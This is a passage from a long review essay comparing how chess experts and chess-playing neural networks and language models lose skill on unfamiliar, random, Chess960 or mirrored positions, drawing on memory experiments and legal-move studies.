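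The most informative experiment would hold difficulty constant and vary rarity. The Connect Four result comes close to this and favours the frequency account, while the chess components that follow piece moves favour the compositional account. Both accounts could be right about different parts of the same network. A program might represent exactly how a knight moves and still use rough heuristics to judge whether a large group of Go stones is safe.

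### A toy calculation

A rating can hide a blind spot almost completely. Suppose a program always loses when one particular configuration appears, but scores 90% against the same opponent in all other games, which corresponds to a lead of about 382 Elo points. Its expected score is 0.9 × (1 − q), where q is the share of games in which the configuration appears.

| Share of games with the configuration | Program's expected score | Apparent Elo lead |
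|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8999991 | 382 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.891 | 365 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.81 | 252 |
| 4 in 9 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Every game | 0 | none |

If the configuration arises in one game in a million, the weakness lowers the network's rating by less than 0.002 Elo points. Testers who looked only at game results would need over 100 billion games to distinguish that loss from chance. The configuration would also have little effect on training. On the AlphaZero schedule described above, it would appear in about 1,400 of the 4.1 billion training positions, assuming it was present in a third of the positions sampled from each game where it arose.

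An opponent who knows about the weakness can raise q by forcing the configuration. The opponent in this example, who would otherwise win one game in ten, can win half the games by forcing it in four games out of nine, and every game by forcing it every time. Even an opponent who would otherwise always lose needs to force it in only half the games to win half of them. The calculation assumes that the opponent can force the configuration and that the program doesn't learn between games. If the configuration can arise only when the program's own moves help create it, the weakness may stay harmless.

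### Which predictions come after the fact

All seven predictions owe something to hindsight, to different degrees. Predictions 4 to 7 owe the most, because KataGo's defeats and the attempts to repair it were public knowledge before the predictions were made. Prediction 3 describes what Sandmann and colleagues had already reported in chess. Predictions 1 and 2 follow from experiments on people that predate these networks, so somebody could have made them in advance, but relevant network results were already available. For example, Leela Zero was two to three times as likely to pass on one rotation of a test board as on the other three.

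Template theory has made more precise predictions about human chess players than about networks. CHREST first predicted a small effect of skill on recall of ordinary random boards, because a larger store of chunks is more likely to contain one that appears by chance. Most researchers believed otherwise, but new experiments supported the prediction. CHREST then predicted a small effect on fully random boards before anyone had measured it, and Gobet and colleagues report that the model also came close to the actual recall scores. The seven predictions for networks give only the direction of each effect, not its size. They would be more convincing if researchers chose a network that nobody had yet attacked and wrote down, before testing it, which positions it should misjudge and by how much.

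## What chess experts lose in unfamiliar positions

Chess masters remember real positions far better than beginners do, but only slightly better when the pieces are placed at random. Psychology textbooks have long illustrated expertise by saying that the advantage disappears on random boards. They took this from Chase and Simon, whose master correctly placed about two pieces on such boards, one fewer than their beginner. De Groot and his students had also found no advantage in 1964 but, according to *Memory for the Meaningless* (Gobet, 1998), thought the result too obvious to publish. The small advantage is still consistent with the usual conclusion that masters have chess knowledge and not an exceptional memory.

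### What survives on a random board

CHREST, a computer model of chess memory, predicted that experts would recall even random boards slightly better than weaker players, because some familiar chunks appear there by chance. The prediction worried Gobet and Simon at first because it contradicted the classic finding that experts have no such advantage, but it led to a correction of that finding.

In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) reviewed published experiments to see whether stronger human players remember random positions better than weaker ones. They found 13 experiments in which players saw random boards of at least 20 pieces for no more than ten seconds. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's experiment. If skill made no difference, a result like this would occur less than twice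 in a thousand times. Seven of the 13 experiments had ten players or fewer, so it isn't surprising that most had not detected a small effect on their own.

Stronger players have only a small advantage on random boards. An extra 400 Elo points added about one correct piece on a random board, compared with about five on a position from a real game, so scrambling removes roughly four fifths of the advantage. Guessing doesn't explain the rest. In one experiment, masters put an average of 2.4 pieces on wrong squares, while experts misplaced 5.5 and class A players 3.9. If stronger players had just guessed more often, they would have misplaced more pieces.

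The effect also appears outside chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 28 samples with 903 people, who tried to remember material such as shuffled lines of computer code, shuffled musical notes and unstructured bridge hands. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41 overall and 0.42 for games. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the overall correlation to 0.29, which would mean expertise accounts for about 8% of the variation in recall instead of 17%. Music had the highest correlation, 0.69, but several of its samples used only five notes with nine possible places each, which leaves little to scramble. Gobet helped write CHREST and both reviews, but other researchers ran most of the experiments in the reviews.

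### Changing a third of the pieces

A random board is an extreme case. To test intermediate positions as well, Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, showed 36 players five kinds of position for 5 seconds each: positions from master games, ordinary random positions, and positions in which they had replaced a third, two thirds or all of the pieces with randomly chosen pieces on random squares. The table gives the percentage of pieces each group recalled for three of the five kinds.

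| Players | Game positions | Random | Truly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 grandmasters | 83.7 | 18.3 | 14.8 |
| 12 masters and experts | 61.3 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| 10 class A and B players | 55.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| 7 class C and D players | 40.1 | 12.3 | 12.0 |

The grandmasters' lead in recall over the weakest group shrank from 44 percentage points on game positions to 6 on random boards and 3 on truly random ones. Rating still correlated with recall on truly random boards, at 0.34 compared with 0.68 on game positions. Gobet and Waters looked for other causes of this remaining correlation and found none. The stronger players did no better on a test of memory for shapes, were no more skilled with the computer mouse, and reported slightly less interest in the random boards.

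The boards with a third of the pieces changed are more of a problem for template theory. CHREST predicted that grandmasters would recall 53% of the pieces, because enough of the position would remain to activate some templates, but they recalled only 28%. Changing the first third of the pieces lowered their recall by about 56 percentage points, and changing the rest lowered it by only another 13.

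Some players said that when a position did not come from a game, they focused on a small part of the board, such as one row or one quarter. When Gobet and Waters restricted CHREST to two rows, its scores came closer to the human ones. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and nobody recorded which players used the strategy. If it is right, the grandmasters stopped looking for familiar patterns while some remained. Either way, the decline is steeper at the start than a gradual loss of chunks would produce, which casts some doubt on the prediction that skill declines gradually as positions become less familiar.

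Experts also see less of a random board at a glance than of a structured one. *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (Reingold, Charness and colleagues, 2001) measured how much of the board players used at once by tracking their eyes and showing the pieces only within a window of varying size around the point where they were looking. Experts took in a far larger area than weaker players on structured positions, but not on random ones.

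### Accidental patterns or deliberate search

Gobet and Simon suggested two possible sources of the remaining advantage besides recognising accidental chunks. Strong players may know the empty board better. They would then notice at once that a1 and c2 are a knight's move apart, and could use this to remember two pieces that would never stand there in a game. Masters are indeed better than novices at saying whether a named square is light or dark. Strong players may also have special strategies for disordered positions, although Gobet and Simon knew of no specific evidence for this in 1996.

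Lories (1987), in *Recall of Random and Non Random Chess Positions*, found that strong players recalled random positions better than weaker players after studying them for 60 seconds, and took this as evidence of some process other than recognizing or building chunks. But at chunking theory's rate of 8 seconds per chunk, a minute is long enough to build about seven new ones. Gobet and Simon pointed out that the positions were also only partly random.

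Bartlett, Boggan and Krawczyk (2013), in *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess*, used brain imaging to look for a special strategy. They compared eleven grandmasters and international masters with eleven weaker players, six of whom rarely played. Each player watched a series of images for 2 seconds each and pressed buttons when one repeated. On normal chessboards, the masters were right 98% of the time and the weaker players 84%. On random boards, the masters fell to 89% and the weaker players scored 86%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

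A region in the left parietal lobe was more active in masters when they saw random boards than normal ones, and the increase was larger than in weaker players. Earlier research had linked this region to the deliberate search for patterns. Players with a larger increase also tended to report tracking more pieces on the random boards. Bartlett and colleagues concluded that masters actively look for structure when they don't recognise any.

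That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The same region is active in many tasks that need attention, and five of the seven regions examined did not follow the predicted pattern. Any extra searching also brought the masters little or no benefit in this task. CHREST reproduces most of the masters' advantage without any special strategy. In an experiment with 20 players, average recall of random boards shown for up to ten seconds was 11.7% for class A players, 17.0% for experts and 23.7% for masters. Three versions of CHREST with increasing numbers of chunks reached 10.5%, 15.6% and 20.3%. The masters led class A players by 12 percentage points, and the program reproduced almost 10 of them. Accidental recognition is probably the main cause of the advantage, though strategy may also contribute.

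### Outside one's own openings

A player who can't remember a scrambled board may still be able to find a good move on it, so memory losses are weak evidence of losses in play. The best-known evidence on play concerns a much milder kind of unfamiliarity. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet studied players who specialised in particular openings, the established sequences of moves that begin a game. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011), these specialists did about one standard deviation of skill better with positions from their own openings than with those from other openings, both in recalling positions and in solving problems. A grandmaster would therefore play only at the level of a master in openings outside their specialty.

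With this drop of 200 Elo points in unfamiliar openings, a player would score about 0.24 points per game against a former equal. That is a large loss, since the positions are still normal chess. However, a grandmaster rated 2500 would keep four fifths of the lead over an average tournament player rated 1500, so most of the skill carries over to openings the grandmaster doesn't play.

It is less clear what the specialists lacked. Some opening knowledge consists of memorised moves that are useful in only one position. Chassy and Gobet examined 76,562 games from 2008 to see how long players followed known sequences, and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 such moves. The specialists' poorer recall suggests that they also lacked patterns, since knowing the next move doesn't by itself help anyone rebuild a position from memory. Players may also choose openings that lead to the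 kinds of position they handle best, so part of the difference could reflect talent or taste instead of practice.

### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960, which the former world champion Bobby Fischer introduced in 1996, removes almost all the benefit of memorised openings. The pawns start in their usual places, but the pieces behind them are shuffled. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) lists three limits on the shuffling: the bishops must stand on squares of different colours, the king must stand between the rooks, and Black's arrangement must mirror White's. These rules allow 960 starting positions, including the ordinary one.

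If people play worse from the other 959, the reason might be that those positions are harder, not that they are unfamiliar. Barthelemy's analysis helps to separate the two. For each move in the opening, he used a chess engine to find the gap Δ, in centipawns, between the best move and the second best. He then calculated the information needed to tell them apart:

difficulty in bits = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10))

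Two equally good moves give 1 bit, a gap of 10 centipawns between them gives about 0.45, and a gap of 50 gives about 0.01. Over the first ten moves by each side, the totals ranged from 2.6 to 17.2 bits. The ordinary starting position was close to the average, so it isn't unusually easy, at least on this measure. Human players tend to think longer where the measure is higher. The measure's weakness is that it rates a choice between two almost equal moves as the hardest, although choosing the worse one makes almost no difference.

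The strongest players still tend to win at Chess960. ChessBase's *The problem with Chess960* attributes this to playing skill and general understanding, citing the match between Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura as an example. This is commentary rather than measurement, but it fits the specialists' result in that players keep their relative order without preparation. Who wins doesn't show how much worse each player plays, because both face the same unfamiliar start, and if their moves became equally worse, the same player could still win.

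A better test would compare the same players' centipawn loss in ordinary chess and Chess960, using starting positions of similar difficulty. Template theory predicts that the extra loss in Chess960 would be largest in the first moves and then shrink. The pawns soon form ordinary chains, and castling puts the king and rook on the same squares as ordinary chess, so familiar chunks should reappear well before the endgame. Changing the starting position also affected a chess network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which had a rating of 2054 in ordinary fast games but only 1539 in Chess960.

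### Choosing moves on scrambled boards

Holding and Reynolds's 1982 experiment, described earlier as evidence for SEEK, tested how players choose moves under much stranger conditions. It is the most direct evidence that stronger players can still find better moves when they have lost most of their memory advantage.

Gobet and Simon dispute the explanation but not the result. The more important limitation for predicting failures is that a difference between strong and weak players does not show how much worse the strong players chose in unfamiliar positions than they normally would. Measuring that would require comparing their choices with those they make in ordinary positions of equal difficulty.

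Experts most likely make up for the loss by searching through possible moves. Chassy and Gobet describe an experiment by Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet in which players faced very complex positions. The stronger players searched deeper and considered more positions than the weaker ones, and some measures of search were about ten times as high as in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and calculate extensively when a position is complex and they have time to think. Complex positions aren't always unfamiliar, but extra calculation would help in both. An expert with only a few seconds should therefore suffer much more from unfamiliarity than one with half an hour.

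### Unfamiliar pieces, familiar rules

An expert could also make a more basic error and misapply the rules when a position looks strange. Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, came close to testing this by changing how the pieces look without changing what they do. Their 18 experts had an average rating of 2231, and their 24 novices knew the rules but had never played in a rated tournament. Each trial showed six miniature boards of 4 × 4 squares, each with a king in one corner and two other pieces. Players had to find the one board with a double check, in which both pieces attack the king. Half of the trials used the usual piece symbols, and half used letters, such as B for a bishop. The pieces were visible only on the board the player was looking at.

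| | Symbols | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average time | 3.6 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Novices' average time | 4.9 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Experts' errors | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Novices' errors | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Replacing the piece symbols with letters slowed experts by 31% and novices by 12%, which cut the experts' lead from 1.3 seconds to 0.8. With symbols, experts' first looks at a board were shorter than novices' across nearly the whole range, from the shortest looks to the longest. With letters, their remaining advantage was in the longer looks. Quick recognition seems to depend on the familiar symbols, while the slower process of working out which squares a piece attacks does not.

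Unfamiliarity slowed the experts but barely reduced their accuracy. Someone who knows how a bishop moves can apply the rule to a letter B, even though the letter triggers no chunk. By contrast, the language models tested in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) proposed illegal moves much more often as positions became less familiar.

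The experiment was too easy to show that human knowledge of the rules is just as reliable on a full board. Even the novices were right more than 99% of the time, which left almost no room for a difference in accuracy. The players had no time limit, learned in advance what the letters meant, and practised for 96 trials. Chess players also know these letters from written records of games, so only their use on a board was new. With three pieces on sixteen squares, nobody had to keep track of a distant rook or a pinned knight (one that cannot move without exposing its king). People are more likely to overlook a rule they know when they have to track such things.

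## What chess networks and language models lose in unfamiliar positions

The first of the seven predictions was that a network's skill declines gradually as positions become less familiar. Two studies that test this directly reached opposing conclusions. One found that a chess network follows the rules in almost all positions, which suggests that it learned them as general rules. The other found that language models propose illegal moves in most positions with randomly placed pieces. Most of the disagreement is explained by the studies' use of different systems and different boards.

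### A chess network on positions missing from its training

Outsiders can't control what a commercial language model is trained on. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, avoided this problem by training their own network. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million adjustable weights. They trained it on positions from online games, each labelled with the best move according to Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions. The removed positions can arise only after a promotion, when a pawn reaches the far row and becomes another piece. In some, for example, White had three queens, and in others one side had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

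The network receives the position as a string of text and picks from a list of 1,968 moves, which covers every move possible in any position. It can pick a move that is illegal in the current position. In a position with 30 legal moves, a random pick from the list would be legal about 1.5% of the time. The earlier networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, on which this one is modelled, chose only among the legal moves, so we can't tell from their games whether they had learned the rules.

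Each test set had about 1,000 positions:

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles of the kinds removed from training | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
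| Starting positions shuffled without Chess960's limits | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The knights-and-rooks boards are deliberately extreme. White has a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights, while Black has only a king. A network that had only memorised which moves go with which boards would almost never find a legal move there, so a 90% legal-move rate is strong evidence that it learned something general about how pieces move.

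Still, the legal-move rate does fall, from 100% in 2,000 ordinary positions to just over 90% on the strangest boards. The kind of error also changes. On the puzzles removed from training, all four illegal moves involved a pinned piece, though the network handled most of the 342 positions with a pin correctly. On the knights-and-rooks boards, Black has nothing that could pin a piece or give check (attack the king), so the errors there must be more elementary, such as moving a piece in a way it can't move or putting it on a square that White already occupies.

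The last column is harder to interpret, because matching the engine's choice is a fair test only when one move is clearly best. That is true of the puzzles, where the network did almost as well on unfamiliar ones as on ordinary ones. A player with three queens often has many winning moves, and picking a different one from Stockfish's does no harm. The problem is worse with a dozen pieces against a lone king. A typical knights-and-rooks board has perhaps 60 or 70 legal moves, so a random legal move would match Stockfish's about as often as the network's did. The network may be unable to find good moves there, or almost any move may win. Measuring centipawn loss would have distinguished these explanations.

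The network's first moves show more clearly what it carried over from ordinary chess. In 72% of the 959 Chess960 starting positions, it played one of two standard opening moves, advancing the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares. Stockfish chose one of those moves in 28% of the positions and varied its choices much more. The best first move depends partly on which pieces stand behind the pawns, but the network mostly repeated standard moves from ordinary chess.

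### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games of ordinary chess, Chess960 and a variant called Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network played five weakened versions of a chess engine in tournament play, and people and other programs on the website Lichess.

| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
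|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Tournament place out of six | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |

Even a small rate of illegal moves adds up over a game. If errors were independent, a network making 40 moves would make at least one illegal move in about 3% of ordinary games, 23% of Chess960 games and 81% of Horde games.

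The network was clearly weaker in the tournament's Chess960 games, where its rating relative to the other players fell by about 200 points. The engines it faced find their moves by search, so they should depend less on familiar positions. Template theory predicts that people's handicap shrinks as familiar structures reappear. The network still had a large handicap even though its games began after full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. This comparison is imperfect because the ordinary games began from standard openings, which were especially familiar to the network. The 9-million-parameter network mentioned earlier lost even more strength in Chess960, and all of that loss came from choosing worse moves because it could play only legal ones.

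On Lichess, by contrast, the network's ratings in ordinary chess and Chess960 were almost equal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents lose their memorised openings in Chess960 too, so the network falls behind less. This is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. The network faced human opponents in only 14% of its ordinary games, compared with 57% of its Chess960 games, and its opponents' average rating was 1572 in ordinary chess and 2041 in Chess960. Unlike a human player, the network also sees only the current board, so it can't tell when a position is about to repeat. It drew 41% of its ordinary games and 14% of its Chess960 games, so this flaw may have lowered its ordinary rating more than its Chess960 rating.

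Horde changes the goal as well as the position, and the network's input doesn't include the new goal. The network's last place is therefore partly a failure to adapt to different rules, which experience with unusual positions in ordinary chess would not fix. It still won 76 of its 500 tournament games. When it played Black, its tendency to capture pieces happened to suit the new goal.

### Language models on familiar, nearby and random boards

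Pleiss and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data of the language models they tested, so they estimated familiarity from a database of master games. They built three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions each occurred at least 1,000 times in the database. Nearly all are from well-known openings.
- Nearby positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, starting from the ordinary setup. None was in the database.
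- Random-placement positions had two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, subject to a few checks that the position was valid.

Each model received the position as text and had to return one move with a short explanation. Centipawn loss was capped at 1,000 per move, and illegal moves received the maximum. The models were GPT-5 (August 2025), Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). All three ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so these results mostly show what the models do without working through the position first.

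| Average centipawn loss (illegal moves) | Familiar | Nearby | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |

GPT-5's figures come from tests with moves written as a starting square and a target square. The other two models' figures come from tests with standard chess notation, in which GPT-5 did slightly worse.

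Most of the loss on random boards comes from the penalty for illegal moves, which accounts for 516 of Gemini's 729 centipawns and 720 of Claude's 830. The two measures are therefore much less independent than they look. For legal moves alone, GPT-5's average loss still rose from 26 centipawns on familiar positions to 292 on nearby ones and 537 on random ones. On the random boards, its legal moves were no better on average than legal moves chosen at random.

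About half of that rise came with the first step away from familiar positions. Grandmasters' recall showed a similar pattern in Gobet and Waters's memory experiment, falling most when the first third of the pieces changed. But several moves are usually good in a familiar opening, whereas ten random moves by each side leave pieces undefended and make an ordinary-looking move much more damaging, so some of the extra loss would occur even if the model were equally good at both kinds of position.

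### What else changed on the random boards

The side to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones and 3.4% of the nearby ones. A player in check must get out of it, which makes most otherwise normal moves illegal. This difference in checks is a serious problem for the comparison. Depending on the model, positions with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of all illegal moves on the random boards.

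When Pleiss and colleagues looked only at positions without check, every model still made more illegal moves on random boards than on nearby ones, so checks don't fully explain the difference. The illegal-move rate of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, rose from 32.7% on nearby boards to 51.7% on random ones.

By a rough calculation, more frequent checks would explain a little under half of the rise in GPT-5's illegal-move rate from nearby to random boards. On nearby boards, it made illegal moves in 64.7% of positions with a check and 27.5% of those without. If those rates had stayed the same on random boards, the extra checks alone would have raised its overall rate from 29% to about 48%. The actual rate was about 70% in the same notation. Only 17 nearby positions had a check, so the share of the rise due to checks could be quite different.

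Failing to answer a check still breaks the rules, and the rule is the same in every position. It is unclear whether unfamiliarity causes the failure. A fair test would compare familiar and unfamiliar positions in which the player to move is in check, ideally with the same number of legal moves.

A limit on answer length also complicates Claude's result. Its interface required a limit, which the researchers set at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). This cut off 200 of Claude's 500 answers on random boards, but only one on nearby boards and none on familiar ones. In every answer that was cut off, Claude had started to reason in ordinary text, although the instructions asked only for a move and a short explanation in a fixed format. Nearly all of the cut-off answers counted as illegal moves.

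Pleiss and colleagues defend counting cut-off answers as illegal moves because Claude did not follow the requested format. Without those answers, its illegal-move rate was still 54.3%. But writing too much is a different failure from not knowing which moves are legal. If every cut-off answer had ended in a legal move, the rate over all 500 random boards would have been about 33%. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 33% to 72%, and even the low end is well above Claude's 17% on nearby boards.

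The models may also have had trouble reading the board. They receive text as tokens, and common strings often become a few familiar tokens while unusual ones break into smaller fragments. A strange position may therefore be harder to decode before the model applies any rule to it. If so, the failure would be partly perceptual, as when people are slower to recognize pieces shown as letters. The study didn't test other ways of presenting the board.

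The study also had no human players. People would probably choose worse moves on these boards too, so worse moves alone don't show that language models differ from people. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) offers a limited human comparison. Its 100 positions came from games that began with six random moves by each side, and five people each looked for the single best move in 20 of them. Scores ranged from 40% to 75%; a player rated 2400 scored 75% and one rated 2265 scored 50%. Strong players find such positions hard, but Epoch AI didn't test them on equally difficult familiar positions or report illegal moves.

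### How a ratio of losses can mislead

Pleiss and colleagues define a "generalization gap" as the loss in unfamiliar positions divided by the loss in familiar ones, so a ratio near 1 indicates good generalisation. They also tested the engine Leela Chess Zero with two seconds of search per position. Its average loss was 3.9 centipawns in its best condition and 53.7 in its worst. The table compares the lowest and highest averages for each system.

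| | Lowest average loss | Highest average loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 648 | 989 | 341 | 1.5 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 3.9 | 53.7 | 50 | 14 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 | 838 | 783 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 830 | 795 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 729 | 715 | 52 |

GPT-3.5 generalises best by this ratio because it plays very badly in all conditions. Pleiss and colleagues warn that the ratio means little for a model that plays no better than random in familiar positions, but their warning doesn't cover the opposite problem, a model whose loss in familiar positions is close to zero. Gemini had the lowest loss of the three newer language models in all three conditions and still has the worst ratio. Leela and GPT-5 have almost the same ratio, although Leela lost about half a pawn per move at its worst and GPT-5 more than eight pawns.

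Very small losses also depend on details of the scoring engine. In one familiar opening position, Leela played a move that masters have used for generations, and the engine scored it as a loss of 13 centipawns. Gemini's average loss on familiar positions is only 14. If a slightly different scoring method reduced that average to 7, Gemini's ratio would double without any change in how it plays unfamiliar positions. The difference in centipawns is more informative here, though the cap of 1,000 limits it for the weakest models.

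Leela lost more in some conditions than in others. This fits a gradual decline, but the positions where it lost more may also have been harder to play. Two seconds of search may have hidden larger errors in the network's first choice.

Leela made no illegal moves, but its engine generates the legal moves and searches only those, so this doesn't show that its network has learned the rules. The network can give an illegal move any score without affecting play. According to lczerolens' *Move Prediction*, the documentation of a tool for studying Leela's networks, most of these networks train only on legal moves, so users should look for the highest-rated legal move. Early versions may have learned more about legality. In *Learning to favor legal moves* (2018), a discussion on the project's forum, a participant explained that training then pushed the probability of illegal moves towards zero.

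To compare Leela with a language model, researchers would have to remove the legal-move filter from Leela or add one to the language model. With a filter, a language model could not make an illegal move, but it could still choose a bad one.

### Tests of later models

Developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, but no published study appears to have tested them on the 1,500 positions that Pleiss and colleagues used. Chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard run by one developer, gives results for ordinary full games. At high reasoning effort, 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's moves and 98.2% of Claude Fable 5.2's were legal at the first attempt, as were 99.8% of moves by a medium-effort version of Gemini 4. The rate was 91.9% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 92.4% for Gemini 3 Flash at its minimal setting and 93.4%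 for Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking. These last three rates fall between those of the model tested by Pleiss and colleagues in familiar and nearby positions, as one would expect, since a game starts in familiar positions and then moves into unfamiliar ones.

The comparison does not separate the effect of newer models from the effect of more reasoning. GPT-5.5 without extended thinking, from April 2026, reached 93.1%, little better than GPT-5. But a low-effort version of Gemini 4 reached 99.7%, so at least some newer models need little reasoning to play legally in ordinary games. Claude Fable 5.2 had played only 11 games, and the two Gemini 4 versions had played 13 and 10, so their rates could still shift. chessbenchllm also gives each model a drawing of the board and the list of moves so far, which makes legal moves easier to find than from a bare string of text.

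The kind of training can make a large difference. On this leaderboard, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, from September 2023, plays legal moves 99.6% of the time without any reasoning, compared with 47.8% for the chat version of GPT-3.5.

*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on an unfamiliar type of question under the ordinary rules of chess. The model had to work backwards from a position, for example by constructing a game of an exact length that could have produced it. It made 24 attempts at 12 problems in each condition, and failed 22 without tools and 18 when it could run code. These figures exaggerate its weakness, because most of the problems were chosen partly for the model's earlier failures on them. But it also failed at least one of two attempts on 47 of the 58 problems in the set before this selection.

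In one case the model found a legal game of 47 half-moves and concluded that a game of 45 was impossible because a pawn would block a bishop's path. In the shorter solution, the bishop passes before the pawn arrives. The model evidently tracked legal moves well enough to construct a whole game, but it treated one possible order of moves as the only one. Pricope suggests that few worked explanations of such problems were available for training, but did not measure this. Pricope also included no easier or more familiar problems for comparison, and puzzles like this one are difficult for people too. The study shows that a strong recent model still has weaknesses in chess reasoning, but not that unfamiliarity causes them.

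### Why the two studies differ

The chess network trained on more than half a billion positions, nearly five times each, all in one fixed text format and always with a legal move as the answer. A general language model instead learns chess from whatever games and discussions appear in its training text, alongside everything else it learns.

In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small language models only on chess positions and their best moves, then tested them on checkmate puzzles. A model trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time. One with the same design, trained on about 55,000 positions from engine games, did so 28.3% of the time. The same type of network can therefore appear to have learned the rules of chess or hardly learned them, depending on its training. The experiment can't show which difference in training mattered most, because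 the second model had fewer positions, less training overall and positions of a different kind from those in the test.

The test boards also differed. Most of the chess network's unfamiliar positions came from real games and had only one unusual feature. Its knights-and-rooks boards were much stranger but contained no checks or pins, while the language models' random boards contained many checks. The fairest available comparison is between the knights-and-rooks boards, where the chess network's illegal-move rate was 9.8%, and the random boards without check, where GPT-4o's was 51.7%. GPT-5 with more reasoning had a rate of only 0.9% on random boards without check, so a general language model can do well there if it works through the position. A direct test would give the chess network the positions that Pleiss and colleagues used, which should be fairly easy because both teams have published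 their code.

Performance therefore fell, as prediction 1 held, but the decline did not always have the predicted shape. The chess network's legal-move rate fell slowly, from 100% to about 97% and then 90%. The quality of its moves seems to have fallen more, at least in Chess960. The language models' performance fell much further, and their move quality dropped sharply at the first step. A network can evidently learn general rules for how pieces move and still rely on familiar positions to choose a good move. This supports the earlier suggestion that the frequency and compositional accounts describe different parts of the same network.

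Rule-keeping also seems to be where people differ most from language models. Reingold and Sheridan's players stayed accurate when the pieces looked unfamiliar, though their task was much simpler than playing on a full board. The language models most often failed by leaving their own king under attack, and the chess network's few errors on unfamiliar puzzles broke the same rule. To follow it, a player must imagine the board after the move and check every line along which an enemy piece could reach the king. Human players sometimes miss such a line too, and nobody has measured how much more often they would do so on a crowded board with randomly placed pieces.

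## Mirrored, rotated and trivially altered positions

Prediction 2 was that a network would judge equivalent positions differently because it gets more practice with one version than another in training. The idea comes from an experiment on human memory. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, showed 25 players positions from around move 20 of obscure master games for 5 seconds each and asked them to rebuild them on a computer. The positions had about 25 pieces.

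Some positions were unchanged. Others had White's and Black's arrangements swapped, were reflected from left to right, or had both changes. When questioned afterwards, none of the players seemed to have noticed what kinds of change they had seen. Swapping the colours made no reliable difference to recall, so the table combines positions with and without that change. It gives the percentage of pieces each group of players placed correctly.

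| Players | Left and right as in the game | Left and right reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 masters | 77.3 | 62.9 |
| 11 experts | 49.7 | 38.6 |
| 9 class A players | 34.5 | 27.5 |

Reversing left and right lowered the players' scores by about 10 percentage points on average. The reversal did not change which pieces attack or defend which, so the drop suggests that chunks record exact squares. If so, a player who knows the pattern "king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2" gets no help from it when the king is on b1 behind pawns on a2, b2 and c2.

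That second pattern is much rarer. In 10,500 games that Gobet and Simon checked, 82% of White's kings and 85% of Black's stood on the three right-hand columns after 20 moves. Exchanging the colours leaves the kings on that side of the board, which may be why it reduced recall so little. A version of CHREST that stored every chunk with the squares it occupied lost 11.4 percentage points when left and right were reversed, close to the human loss. Players' mistakes were also consistent with recognising fewer chunks. Experts left out an average of 4.3 pieces on unchanged boards and 7.6 on boards reflected only from left to right, but put about the same number on wrong squares (7.8 and 7.4).

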